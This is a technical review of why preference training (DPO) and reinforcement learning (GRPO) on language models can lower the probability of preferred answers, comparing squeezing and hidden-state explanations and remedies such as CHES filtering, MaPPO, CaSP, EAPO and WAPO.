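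Ren concedes in his thesis that the squeezing effect cancels in this case, and notes that Razin and colleagues also found the one-step analysis insufficient. If squeezing lowers the probability of preferred responses in DPO, it must do so through contexts that the preferred and rejected responses do not share.

### A preferred token can fall anyway

Razin and colleagues tested the simplest case of a shared context, where each response is a single token. They used prompts from the Persona dataset, which present a statement and ask whether the model agrees. They fine-tuned three models for one epoch to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

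| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | forms of "yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
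| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the preferred token, such as the same word with a space before it. When the answers had similar meanings, much of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" made the model more likely to say "Yes".

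Squeezing cannot explain these falls, because the two steps share a context and so their squeezing terms cancel. Even without the cancellation, squeezing would usually raise the preferred token's probability. That token already held most of the probability on average and was usually the top token, and a penalty on any other token makes the top token more likely.

The experiment also shows that displacement does not require long responses or many training examples, which earlier papers had suggested as causes. Displacement still occurred without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO instead of DPO.

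### How the hidden state carries the preferred token down

The cancellation argument assumes a fixed hidden state. Razin and colleagues let the hidden state h move, using the unconstrained features model from the previous section. The difference between the two log-probabilities is ⟨h, W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}⟩, so a training step moves h in the direction W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}. Each token's logit then changes by about

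Δz_i ≈ s‖h‖²(1[i = y⁺] − 1[i = y⁻]) + s⟨W_i, W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}⟩

The first term comes from training the unembeddings and is the one that remains after the cancellation. The second comes from moving the hidden state. Subtracting the probability-weighted average of these changes gives the change in the preferred token's log-probability:

Δ log p_{y⁺} ≈ s‖h‖²(1 − p_{y⁺} + p_{y⁻}) + s⟨W_{y⁺} − W̄, W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}⟩

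where W̄ is again the average unembedding. The first part is always positive. The preferred token can fall only if the second part is negative and larger, which requires other likely tokens to fit the direction W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻} better than the preferred token itself does.

Razin and colleagues' first theorem covers this case in the limit of very small steps. It shows that the preferred token falls more, or rises less, when this quantity is larger:

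⟨W_{y⁺}, W_{y⁻}⟩ + Σ_z p_z⟨W_z, W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}⟩

The sum runs over all tokens z other than the preferred and rejected ones. The first term measures how similar the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens are. The second measures how well the other tokens align with the direction of the update, with likely tokens counting more. Their second theorem describes which of the other tokens gain probability. The log-probability of z grows in proportion to ⟨W_z, W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}⟩, up to a constant shared by all of these tokens.

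The next example uses made-up vectors with h = (1, 0) and s = 0.1. The first coordinate of each vector sets the token's starting logit. The second roughly represents meaning, and is above zero for negative answers and below zero for positive ones.

| Token | W_i | Before | After training W only | After training W and h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (3, 1) | 0.665 | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| Yes | (2, −3) | 0.245 | 0.231 | 0.362 |
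| Never (rejected) | (1, 3) | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.029 |

"No" and "Never" both point up, "Never" further than "No", so subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (2, −2), which points down, toward "Yes". When the step updates only W, the probability of "No" rises, as it must by the cancellation argument. When the step also updates h, the probability of "No" falls and that of "Yes" rises by nearly half. The loss still improves because the gap between "No" and "Never" grows.

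Training a model to prefer one negative answer over another can lead it to give a positive answer, because subtracting the two answers' unembeddings cancels the part of their meaning they share, and what remains can point in almost any direction. Razin and colleagues found that in real unembeddings, W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻} often had a large component perpendicular to W_{y⁺}.

### Longer responses and the CHES score

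For longer responses, every position in the rejected response can affect every position in the preferred one. Razin and colleagues' third theorem sums these effects, weighting the inner product of each pair of hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions at the two positions.

The leak formula from the previous section gives this coefficient. Let q be the prediction at a position of the preferred response, and p the prediction at a position of the rejected one. The coefficient for the downward push on the preferred token is

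α = 1[y⁺ = y⁻] + Σ_j p_j q_j − p_{y⁺} − q_{y⁻}

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the tokens at those two positions. If they are different and both unlikely, α is roughly Σ_j p_j q_j, the overlap between the two predictions. A penalty on y⁻ then makes the tokens that are likely in both contexts more likely, at the expense of y⁺. This is squeezing that has leaked from one context to another, so Razin and colleagues' theory already contains it. The two accounts disagree about how much of the fall it causes.

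Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients were mostly positive in practice. They set all of them to 1, which leaves the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden states that predict the tokens of the preferred response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. A high score means the rejected response overlaps strongly with the preferred one, relative to the preferred response's overlap with itself. Computing the score takes one pass through the model and no training.

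Razin and colleagues tested whether this similarity score predicts the falls by ranking the response pairs in UltraFeedback from lowest to highest score. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B separately on sets of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in each higher-scoring set, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls, and neither did the inner product of the responses' final hidden states. Results on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, were similar.

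The score also depends heavily on response length. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, the score would be L⁺(L⁻ − L⁺), where L⁺ and L⁻ are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected responses, so it would be positive whenever the rejected response was longer. Real hidden states differ, but nearly all their inner products are positive, and Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses.

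A longer rejected response also means more negative steps for each positive one, so the squeezing account predicts larger falls in the preferred response's probability for the same pairs. The ranking experiment shows that CHES identifies the harmful pairs, but not that similarity causes the harm.

### Training to refuse can reduce refusals

The practical danger is clearest in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, they sampled two responses from the model itself. Another model labelled whether each response was a refusal. They preferred refusals to other responses and used a reward model to break ties.

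After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell similarly on held-out prompts. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both sampled responses were refusals. The model was then trained to prefer one refusal over another, much as in training to prefer "No" over "Never", and probability moved to answers that complied. The refusal rate dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, but it also dropped when they trained only on pairs of non-refusals, so pairs of refusals weren't the only cause.

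DPO raised the refusal rate when trained on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Keeping up to 15 percent gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more of the data was kept. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which takes an extra positive step on the preferred response, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did.

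Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to score low, so the filter tended to keep pairs whose responses clearly differed in behaviour. A simple rule that kept only such pairs might give much of the same benefit.

These results fit the squeezing account poorly. Ren and Sutherland expect on-policy data to do less harm, because responses sampled from the model are fairly likely when training begins. Here, training on the models' own samples caused severe displacement, whereas preferred responses became more likely after training on responses from a range of other models, labeled by human raters.

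Squeezing could still have contributed later in training. The responses came from the model as it was before DPO, and training kept penalising the same rejected text. Repeated penalties can make a likely token unlikely, and further penalties then sharpen the distribution, as happened with the seven penalties on "blue". But this wouldn't explain why the responses from other models caused no displacement.

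### Ren's reply: most contexts are not shared

Ren answers the cancellation argument by noting that two responses share a context only at the beginning. In his example, the preferred response starts "I think" and the rejected one starts "I don't believe". Squeezing cancels at the second token as well as the first, because "think" and "don't" both follow the prompt and "I", although Ren says that only the first token's contributions cancel fully. From the third token on, the contexts differ, so no positive step directly opposes the negative steps.

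This shows that squeezing can occur along the rejected response. To lower the preferred response's probability, it must also affect that response's contexts, where it competes with the positive steps. Ren accepts that the direct upward push on a preferred response is stronger than the downward push from its own rejected partner. He attributes the fall in probability to the rejected responses of all the other training examples. Each has only a small effect, but there are thousands of them, and he argues that they all push probability toward the same few likely tokens.

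The other examples also contain preferred responses, though, and the positive steps on those affect other responses too. A positive step lowers the logits of likely tokens, just as a negative step raises them. If the two effects were the same size, they would largely cancel.

Positive and negative steps may differ partly because positive steps shrink as their targets become likely, while negative steps approach full size as their targets become unlikely. Supervised fine-tuning makes the preferred tokens likely before DPO begins, so the positive steps start small. Longer fine-tuning makes them even smaller, which would also explain why preferred responses then lost probability faster.

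Ren used a very small model, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, to test the idea that paired steps do not cancel. The model predicts each token from the one before it, using a fixed random hidden state for each preceding token, and only the unembeddings are trained. He generated positive and negative sequences of equal length from random tokens. Training on the positive sequences alone made the predictions flatter, while training on both kinds made them more peaked.

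The hidden states were fixed, so their movement can't have caused the sharpening. But sharpening alone doesn't show that any squeezing remained. Even when squeezing cancels exactly, repeating the step s(e_{y⁺} − e_{y⁻}) keeps raising the logit of y⁺ until that token has nearly all the probability. To support Ren's explanation, a test would have to show that the preferred tokens lost probability.

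### What would tell the two accounts apart

Movement of the hidden states better explains the single-token experiments and the lost refusals. Squeezing more naturally explains the broad pattern in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, where unrelated text lost probability and the most likely tokens gained it, even after random words. Razin and colleagues can in principle calculate how any response's probability changes, but they say it is hard to describe in general which kinds of response gain. Ren and Sutherland regard the two accounts as compatible and leave a full comparison to later work.

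Freezing everything except the unembeddings would more cleanly separate the effect of leaks between contexts from the effect of changes in the hidden states. If preferred responses still lost probability, leaks between contexts would be enough to cause displacement. If they gained probability, the hidden states would have to be involved. The same experiment on the "No" and "Never" prompts should make "No" more likely, since the squeezing terms cancel there.

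Another approach is to vary the probability of the rejected response while holding the CHES score and the lengths constant, since squeezing depends on the model's token probabilities and CHES does not. It would also help to record which tokens gain probability at each position. Under squeezing, these should be the tokens that were most likely before the step. Under the hidden-state account, they should be the tokens whose unembeddings align with W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}.

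### Fine-tuning on the rejected responses first

To counter the squeezing effect, Ren and Sutherland propose making the rejected responses more likely before penalising them, because penalising an unlikely token sharpens the distribution. They run supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected responses, then apply DPO as usual.

Although this extra training first teaches the model the text that DPO is meant to suppress, Ren and Sutherland point out that both responses are reasonable in many pairs. After it, the probabilities of the other tracked responses fell more slowly during DPO. The total probability of the most likely tokens also dropped at the start of DPO, as expected if many of the penalties now fall on likely tokens.

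They compared the resulting model with one fine-tuned only on preferred responses. Both were fine-tuned for two epochs and then given identical DPO training. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku judged which model's responses were more helpful. The table shows how often the model with the remedy won.

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.473 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.652 | 0.515 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.605 |
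| 6 | 0.667 | 0.543 |

Before DPO, the model with the remedy did slightly worse, so the extra text did not help by itself. The model gained an advantage only once DPO began to penalise the rejected responses. Both judges gave it a smaller advantage after six epochs than after four, possibly because the rejected responses had become unlikely again, although changes of this size may also be noise.

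Filtering by CHES changes the data instead of the model. We can't compare it directly with extra fine-tuning from these experiments, because Ren and Sutherland measured helpfulness and Razin and colleagues measured refusals. But there is reason to doubt that extra fine-tuning would work in the refusal experiment. The rejected responses there were samples from the model, so they were already fairly likely, which is what extra fine-tuning is meant to achieve, and the refusal rate still fell.

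A major drawback of filtering is that it worked in that experiment only when it discarded at least 85 percent of the pairs. Fine-tuning on rejected responses keeps all the data, but it is risky when those responses are harmful, because DPO then has to remove behaviour that the fine-tuning has just reinforced.

### Tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters

Ren's September 2025 thesis still describes the experimental support as limited to models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Lan's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), reports preference training on five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3 families. For each prompt, the initial model generated eight responses, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as the training pair.

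Lan compares DPO with a modified version called Maximum a Posteriori Preference Optimization (MaPPO). The log-probabilities show severe displacement under DPO:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −14.3 | −43.4 | 29.1 |
| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 | 321.7 |
| After MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 | 310.7 |

Lan calls the fall in both responses' probabilities the squeezing effect, which names the result after one possible cause. The fall alone does not show where the probability went. It does show that sampling the pairs from the initial model doesn't prevent displacement, which is consistent with the refusal experiment.

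MaPPO multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by Δ, the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses. Δ lies between 0 and 1. In Lan's example, two correct answers to an arithmetic problem score 0.95 and 0.91, so Δ is 0.04. This almost removes the penalty on the rejected answer, so the training is close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred one.

In a shared context with a fixed hidden state, the combined change to the logits becomes

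s(e_{y⁺} − Δe_{y⁻} − (1 − Δ)p)

The last term lowers the logits of likely tokens, so the update now counteracts squeezing. A smaller penalty also pushes the hidden state less strongly away from the rejected response. Pairs with nearly equal scores are often similar in content too, and Razin and colleagues would discard those pairs. MaPPO's success is therefore compatible with both explanations.

The gains were largest on some of the bigger models. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions, MaPPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 45.5 percent under DPO to 59.2 percent, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 11.6 to 15.3 percent. MaPPO also avoided most of the decline that DPO caused on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The 7B model scored 81.7 percent before preference training, 71.3 percent after DPO and 80.1 percent after MaPPO.

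## Reinforcement learning: does penalising wrong answers narrow or widen the model's choices?

When an automatic check marks a model's sampled answers right or wrong, GRPO takes positive steps on the right ones and negative steps on the wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues find that training on the wrong answers alone keeps the model's answers diverse. Peng and colleagues argue that these negative steps still move probability toward the top token, as the squeezing effect predicts.

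Both groups measure diversity with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, a model that tries different approaches has an advantage over one that repeats the same attempt.

Peng and colleagues use a formula to connect concentration to pass@k. If K samples reach the same context, the expected number of different next tokens among them is Σ_v (1 − (1 − p_v)^K). With the peaked distribution after "The sky is", ten samples contain 2.4 different tokens on average. After five consecutive penalties on "green", which raise the probability of "blue" to 0.997, the average falls to 1.03.

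### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, sampling eight answers per problem. One version trained only on the right answers and another only on the wrong ones. They also tried a weighted version, which used both but multiplied the rewards for right answers by 0.1 and kept the penalties at full strength. The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

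| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on wrong answers raised accuracy on MATH almost as much as GRPO did, without lowering pass@256. Training only on right answers lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The AIME results show the same pattern but are weaker evidence, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and each one is worth 3.3 points.

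Entropy on the test problems followed the same pattern. It stayed close to its starting value when training used only wrong answers, dropped quickly when training used only right answers, and fell more gradually under GRPO.

Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode off. On MATH, training with penalties alone brought its pass@1 to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent it scores with thinking on. GRPO reached 93.9 percent, while training with rewards alone did not improve the score.

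After hundreds of gradient steps on wrong answers alone, however, performance declined noticeably. The weighted version did not have this problem, so even a small amount of reward seems to stabilise training.

### Following probabilities by rank

At each position in the sampled answers, Peng and colleagues recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely token, the second most likely and so on, then averaged the values for each rank across positions. They tracked these averages while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on easier problems.

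Under GRPO, the average log-probability of the Qwen model's top token rose almost to 0, which corresponds to a probability of 1. The average for the second token fell below −8, a probability of about 0.0003, and the average for the third fell below −10. Training on right answers alone made the sampled tokens match the top token even faster. Training on wrong answers alone slowed this concentration but did not stop it, and Peng and colleagues attribute the concentration that still occurred to squeezing.

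Their accuracy results nevertheless agree with those of Zhu and colleagues. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an average pass@256 of 76.4 percent across six mathematics benchmarks. This rose to 80.3 percent after training on wrong answers alone, fell to 72.5 percent after training on right answers alone, and was 76.1 percent after GRPO. The differences were much smaller for the Llama model, which scored 68.9 percent before training and 69.7 percent after training on wrong answers alone.

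The two groups' measures of concentration can also give different results without either being wrong. Suppose the second most likely token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 in a context where the top token has nearly all the rest. Its log-probability drops by 4.6, but the entropy drops by less than 0.01. An average of log-probabilities gives heavy weight to contexts where the model was already almost certain, even though these contexts contribute almost nothing to entropy or to the variety of the answers.

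The slow concentration doesn't have to come from squeezing either, since a model that learns which tokens are right also becomes more confident in them. To separate these two causes, we need to know what penalties do on average when the model itself generates the wrong tokens.

### The average update on the model's own samples

In an example with a single context, every token is either right or wrong, and the wrong tokens have a total probability of P_wrong. The model samples one token, and training takes a negative step on that token if it is wrong and no step if it is right.

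A right token never receives a penalty itself. Each wrong token y comes up with probability p_y, and penalising it raises the right token's logit by η p_i. Adding this up over the wrong tokens gives

average change for a right token = η p_i P_wrong

A wrong token gains in the same way when the model samples one of the other wrong tokens, which have a total probability of P_wrong − p_i. When the model samples the token itself, its logit falls by η(1 − p_i). Together this gives

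average change for a wrong token = η p_i(P_wrong − p_i) − η p_i(1 − p_i) = −η p_i(1 − P_wrong)

On average, the logits of the right tokens rise and those of the wrong tokens fall. For two right tokens i and j, the log of their probability ratio changes by η P_wrong(p_i − p_j), so the most likely right token becomes more likely relative to the other right ones. The gaps between wrong tokens narrow, because the logit of the most likely one falls the most.

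The table shows the effect of this average change on the peaked distribution with η = 1. In one case the check rejects "dark" and "green", and in the other it rejects only "blue".

| Token | Before | "Dark" and "green" wrong | Only "blue" wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.761 |
| grey | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.147 |
| clear | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| dark | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| green | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
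| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

When "blue" is right, "grey" and "clear" lose a little probability even though they are also right. This squeezing is very weak. A negative step on "green" alone raised "blue" by 0.094, but here "blue" gains only 0.004 on average because the model samples a wrong token only 3 percent of the time.

When "blue" is wrong, the model samples it 80 percent of the time, so nearly all the steps penalise the most likely token and the distribution widens. The most likely correct token, "grey", still gains the most, with its probability rising by 0.027 of the 0.039 that "blue" loses.

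The two groups' claims are largely compatible. Penalties widen the model's choices where its most likely token is wrong and narrow them slightly where it is right. Peng and colleagues are correct that the most likely right token gains on the other right tokens, and the earlier result about unpenalised tokens means that no penalty on a wrong token can reverse this. But it gains at a rate proportional to P_wrong, so the gain slows as the model makes fewer mistakes. This is consistent with the high pass@256 that both groups measured.

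Real training judges whole answers, and a token that is reasonable in itself can appear in an answer that ends up wrong. Let f_i be the chance that the answer turns out wrong after token i, and let F be the average of f_i over the tokens the model might sample. The same calculation then gives an average change of

η p_i(F − f_i)

A token's logit rises if answers that continue with it fail less often than average.

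### Why rewards and penalties differ at all

Rewarding right tokens produces the same average update as penalising wrong ones. A positive step on a right token raises its logit by η(1 − p_i), and positive steps on the other right tokens lower it. On average, the logit of a right token again changes by η p_i P_wrong, and that of a wrong token by −η p_i(1 − P_wrong).

Zhu and colleagues write down two objectives, one that maximises the total probability of right answers and one that minimises the total probability of wrong answers. The two totals sum to one, so the objectives have identical gradients. The average update therefore cannot explain why one kind of training preserved pass@256 and the other lowered it.

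Their token-level analysis makes the two look more different than they are. It also differentiates the target's probability instead of its log-probability, which adds a factor of p_y and makes penalties on unlikely tokens look tiny. The loss they trained with divides by the token's old probability, which cancels this factor at the start of each batch. An unlikely token therefore receives nearly the full penalty when the model samples it.

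The difference between rewards and penalties must come from how training departs from the average. For example, Zhu and colleagues divide each answer's loss by its length, and right and wrong answers can differ in length. They also take several steps on each batch of samples, so the later steps are slightly off-policy.

Chance in sampling may matter more. If the model always answers a question correctly, using either of two equally likely opening tokens, the average update is zero. But a single positive step with η = 1 raises the probability of whichever token was sampled from 0.50 to 0.73. The model then samples that token more often, and training reinforces it again. Choshen and colleagues produced this sharpening when they gave every token the same reward. Training on wrong answers alone takes no steps on such a question, because the model never gets it wrong.

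On questions that the model always gets wrong, rewards alone produce no gradient steps, while penalties move the model in random directions. This would fit the results on MATH, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 63 percent of the test problems correctly before training, so most of its samples were right.

This explanation would also fit a failure that Peng and colleagues report on SynLogic, a logic puzzle dataset. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 3.1 percent of the puzzles on the first attempt. GRPO raised this to 34.0 percent, but the weighted version, in which penalties count ten times as much as rewards, lowered it to 0.8 percent. With the weighted version, pass@128 also fell, from 28.7 to 3.9 percent. Neither group tested this explanation directly. A simple test would be to train only on right answers but skip every question for which all the samples were right.

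### Training on one kind of token at a time

The average update combines penalties on likely and unlikely tokens. YSS and colleagues separated the two by training SmolLM3-3B on NuminaMath-LEAN, a set of mathematics problems, and masking the loss so that only one kind of token affected each run. A peak is a sampled token with a probability of at least C(p), and a valley is a sampled token with a lower probability.

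| Tokens used in training | Entropy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks in above-average answers | Fell | Stable, but stopped improving early |
| Valleys in above-average answers | Rose | Collapsed into random text |
| Peaks in below-average answers | Rose | Collapsed into random text |
| Valleys in below-average answers | Fell | Often improved early, then collapsed into repetition |

The entropy changes match the earlier theory in all four cases, and YSS and colleagues report similar trends for Qwen3-4B. The last row is the clearest evidence of squeezing in reinforcement learning. Penalising unlikely tokens helps at first, perhaps because many of them are mistakes, but eventually the model becomes confident and repetitive.

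The average update helps explain why each kind of penalty fails on its own. If answers fail equally often whether or not the model chooses a common word such as "the", the logit of "the" should not change. Penalising the wrong answers in which the model samples "the" lowers its logit by η p_i(1 − p_i)F on average. When the model samples some other token in a wrong answer, squeezing raises the logit of "the", by the same amount on average.

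If "the" is the only high-probability token in its context and training penalises only high-probability tokens, its logit keeps falling, and probability moves from ordinary words to unlikely ones. If training penalises only low-probability tokens, the logit of "the" keeps rising. In on-policy training, squeezing therefore helps keep the probabilities of common tokens stable, and it becomes harmful when something upsets the balance between these two kinds of penalty.

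Clipping can destabilise training. The ratio between a token's current and old probability varies most for unlikely tokens, so clipping mostly removes updates for those tokens. When YSS and colleagues tightened the limit on negative updates for SmolLM3-3B on a question-answering task, they removed the penalties most likely to cause squeezing, but entropy rose and training collapsed.

Training was also unstable when it penalised every token in below-average answers. SmolLM3-3B learned quickly and then collapsed, which resembled the decline that Zhu and colleagues saw after hundreds of steps. Training on every token in above-average answers worked about as well as DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO.

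### Four changes to the update

Researchers have responded to these problems in quite different ways. The table lists four methods and how each treats wrong and right answers.

| Method | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| CaSP | Penalty 10 percent larger if the sampled token was the top token | 1 percent of the positive step shared among the top three tokens |
| EAPO | Larger penalties where the model was confident, smaller ones where it was uncertain | Larger rewards where the model was uncertain |
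| WAPO | No update | Ordinary GRPO update |
| SPS | Ordinary GRPO update, then extra training that raises some unlikely answers | The same |

**CaSP** (Candidate-aware Support Preservation), by Peng and colleagues, changes only the 20 percent of positions in each answer where entropy is highest. The percentages in the table are its settings for mathematics. According to the earlier result, a small extra penalty on the top token cannot lower entropy, because that token is always a peak. But CaSP leaves penalties on lower-ranked tokens at full strength, so it counteracts squeezing without removing its cause.

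On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CaSP averaged 43.4 percent at pass@1 and 80.5 percent at pass@256 over the six mathematics benchmarks. Training on wrong answers alone averaged 39.5 percent at pass@1 and 80.3 percent at pass@256, so CaSP's advantage over that method was mostly at pass@1. CaSP scored higher than GRPO by 1.7 points at pass@1 and 4.4 points at pass@256.

GRPO lowered pass@128 for the larger Qwen2.5-32B from 75.9 to 71.6 percent, while the better of two CaSP settings raised it to 76.5 percent. On SynLogic, CaSP raised pass@128 to 55.1 percent, compared with 48.6 percent for GRPO.

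CaSP needs no extra samples, and training a 7B model on mathematics took about 120 hours of H100 GPU time. But it adds several settings to tune. Peng and colleagues used different values for mathematics, logic and code, and began the logic runs with 50 steps of ordinary GRPO. Applying CaSP at every position instead of only the uncertain ones lowered pass@1 by 9.3 points.

Entropic Advantage Policy Optimization (EAPO), by Yeo and colleagues, keeps each answer's average weight the same but redistributes it among the tokens according to entropy. To motivate this, they cut off wrong answers from Qwen3-4B-Base and let the model continue each one 64 times. The continuations reached the right answer 7.0 percent of the time when the cut was at a point where the model had been confident, and 16.3 percent of the time when it had been uncertain. Heavy penalties at uncertain points could therefore remove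 continuations that would have reached the right answer.

On the same model, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 24.5 percent with GRPO and 31.0 percent with EAPO, and pass@32 was 50.4 percent with GRPO and 61.3 percent with EAPO. For Qwen3-4B, which had already received further training before these experiments, the gains were only about 2 points on each measure. EAPO requires no additional model or sampling.

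CaSP adds penalties only where entropy is high, while EAPO reduces them there. But neither strengthens penalties on unlikely tokens at uncertain positions, where YSS and colleagues found most valleys. Comparing the two methods directly would help show whether the token's rank or the entropy of the context matters more.

YSS and colleagues avoid the problem altogether with **Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO)**, which keeps only answers that scored above their group's average. If all the answers to a question score the same, it doesn't update the model. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the average update is the gradient of the success rate q, multiplied by 1 − q.

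The factor 1 − q distinguishes WAPO from training only on right answers. When every sampled answer to a question is right, WAPO takes no step, while positive-only training still does. In a comparison on NuminaMath-LEAN, WAPO improved for longer. YSS and colleagues attribute this partly to the probability ratios in the WAPO loss. However, Zhu and colleagues' version of positive-only training also uses such ratios, so the factor 1 − q may be the more important difference.

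The experiments cover Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma3-4B. WAPO did best on the two benchmarks that require a model to search for and combine several pieces of information. On the harder one, OTT-QA, Qwen3-4B scored 9.9 percent higher with WAPO than with the next best stable method. WAPO also had the best pass@k on both, so removing penalties did not reduce diversity there.

On mathematics, WAPO performed only about as well as the other methods, and it often learned more slowly at first. YSS and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B models trained on NuminaMath-LEAN. On AIME 2025, the models trained with GRPO averaged 45.1 percent and those trained with WAPO averaged 38.4 percent. Like GRPO, WAPO also learns nothing from a question when every sampled answer is wrong.

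These comparisons used unusually loose clipping. YSS and colleagues tuned the baselines and chose a clipping limit for GRPO that never stops a penalty, however far the token's probability has fallen. Zhu and colleagues stopped each penalty once the token's probability had fallen by 20 percent. Some of WAPO's advantage in stability may therefore depend on how strongly the baselines penalised wrong answers.

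**SPS**, the method that *SPS* introduces, keeps the penalties and tries to repair their effects afterwards. Each round begins with ordinary GRPO, with eight samples per question. A further phase trains the model to imitate three of the eight, with a preference for answers the model considers unlikely. *SPS* calls this phase inverse reinforcement learning, but in practice it is close to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own samples. (The printed loss has a minus sign that would push the model away from those samples, contrary to the description.)

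The additional phase takes positive steps on unlikely text, which tends to widen the distribution. Like Ren and Sutherland's idea of fine-tuning on rejected responses before DPO, it takes extra computation and makes some wrong answers more likely. Many of the unlikely answers are wrong, and *SPS* adds right answers only when there are too few wrong ones to fill a batch.

In the main result that *SPS* reports, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached a pass@128 of 63.3 percent on BRUMO, a mathematics competition, with the paper's method and 53.3 percent with GRPO, a difference of three problems out of 30. The evidence that squeezing was the original problem is also indirect. *SPS* reports that pass@128 on AIME 2025 stopped rising steadily during GRPO, but rewarding right answers can have the same effect, as the experiments with right answers alone show.

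### Penalties and rewards that reach other answers

All of these methods adjust the update at the sampled token's own position. But a gradient step on one answer also affects other answers with similar hidden states, as in DPO. These effects can be large because answers to the same question share many words and reasoning steps.

Ren's thesis discusses the effect of penalising wrong answers in GRPO, drawing on *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes "lazy likelihood displacement", in which penalising wrong answers to a question causes right answers to the same question to gain very little probability during training, or even lose some. A wrong answer may contain many sound steps, and penalising those steps also lowers the probability of right answers that use them.

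Their remedy finds the tokens in wrong answers whose penalties most harm right answers, and weakens those penalties. Ren reports that this improved average results on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models. Unlike CaSP, the method chooses tokens by their effect on other answers rather than by their rank in their own context.

Rewards can also leak, and this may be a bigger problem for agents, models that act in an environment over many turns. *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Agents trained with GRPO often repeat useless actions. A common explanation is that these actions sometimes occur in successful attempts and so receive undeserved rewards.

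Liu and colleagues reply that a harmful action should occur even more often in failed attempts. If the agent chooses an action with probability q, and the action's failure rate is higher than that of the alternatives by r, the average update is proportional to −qr(1 − q). This is the formula η p_i(F − f_i) in different notation. They confirmed that certain repeated actions were more common in failed attempts, yet the agent repeated some of them more consistently during training.

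They also consider whether squeezing could be responsible. In a setting with one good action and two flawed ones, they prove that penalising the worse flawed action may raise the other's probability, but that this probability cannot rise relative to the good action's. The proof assumes that each flawed action fails more often than its alternatives do on average.

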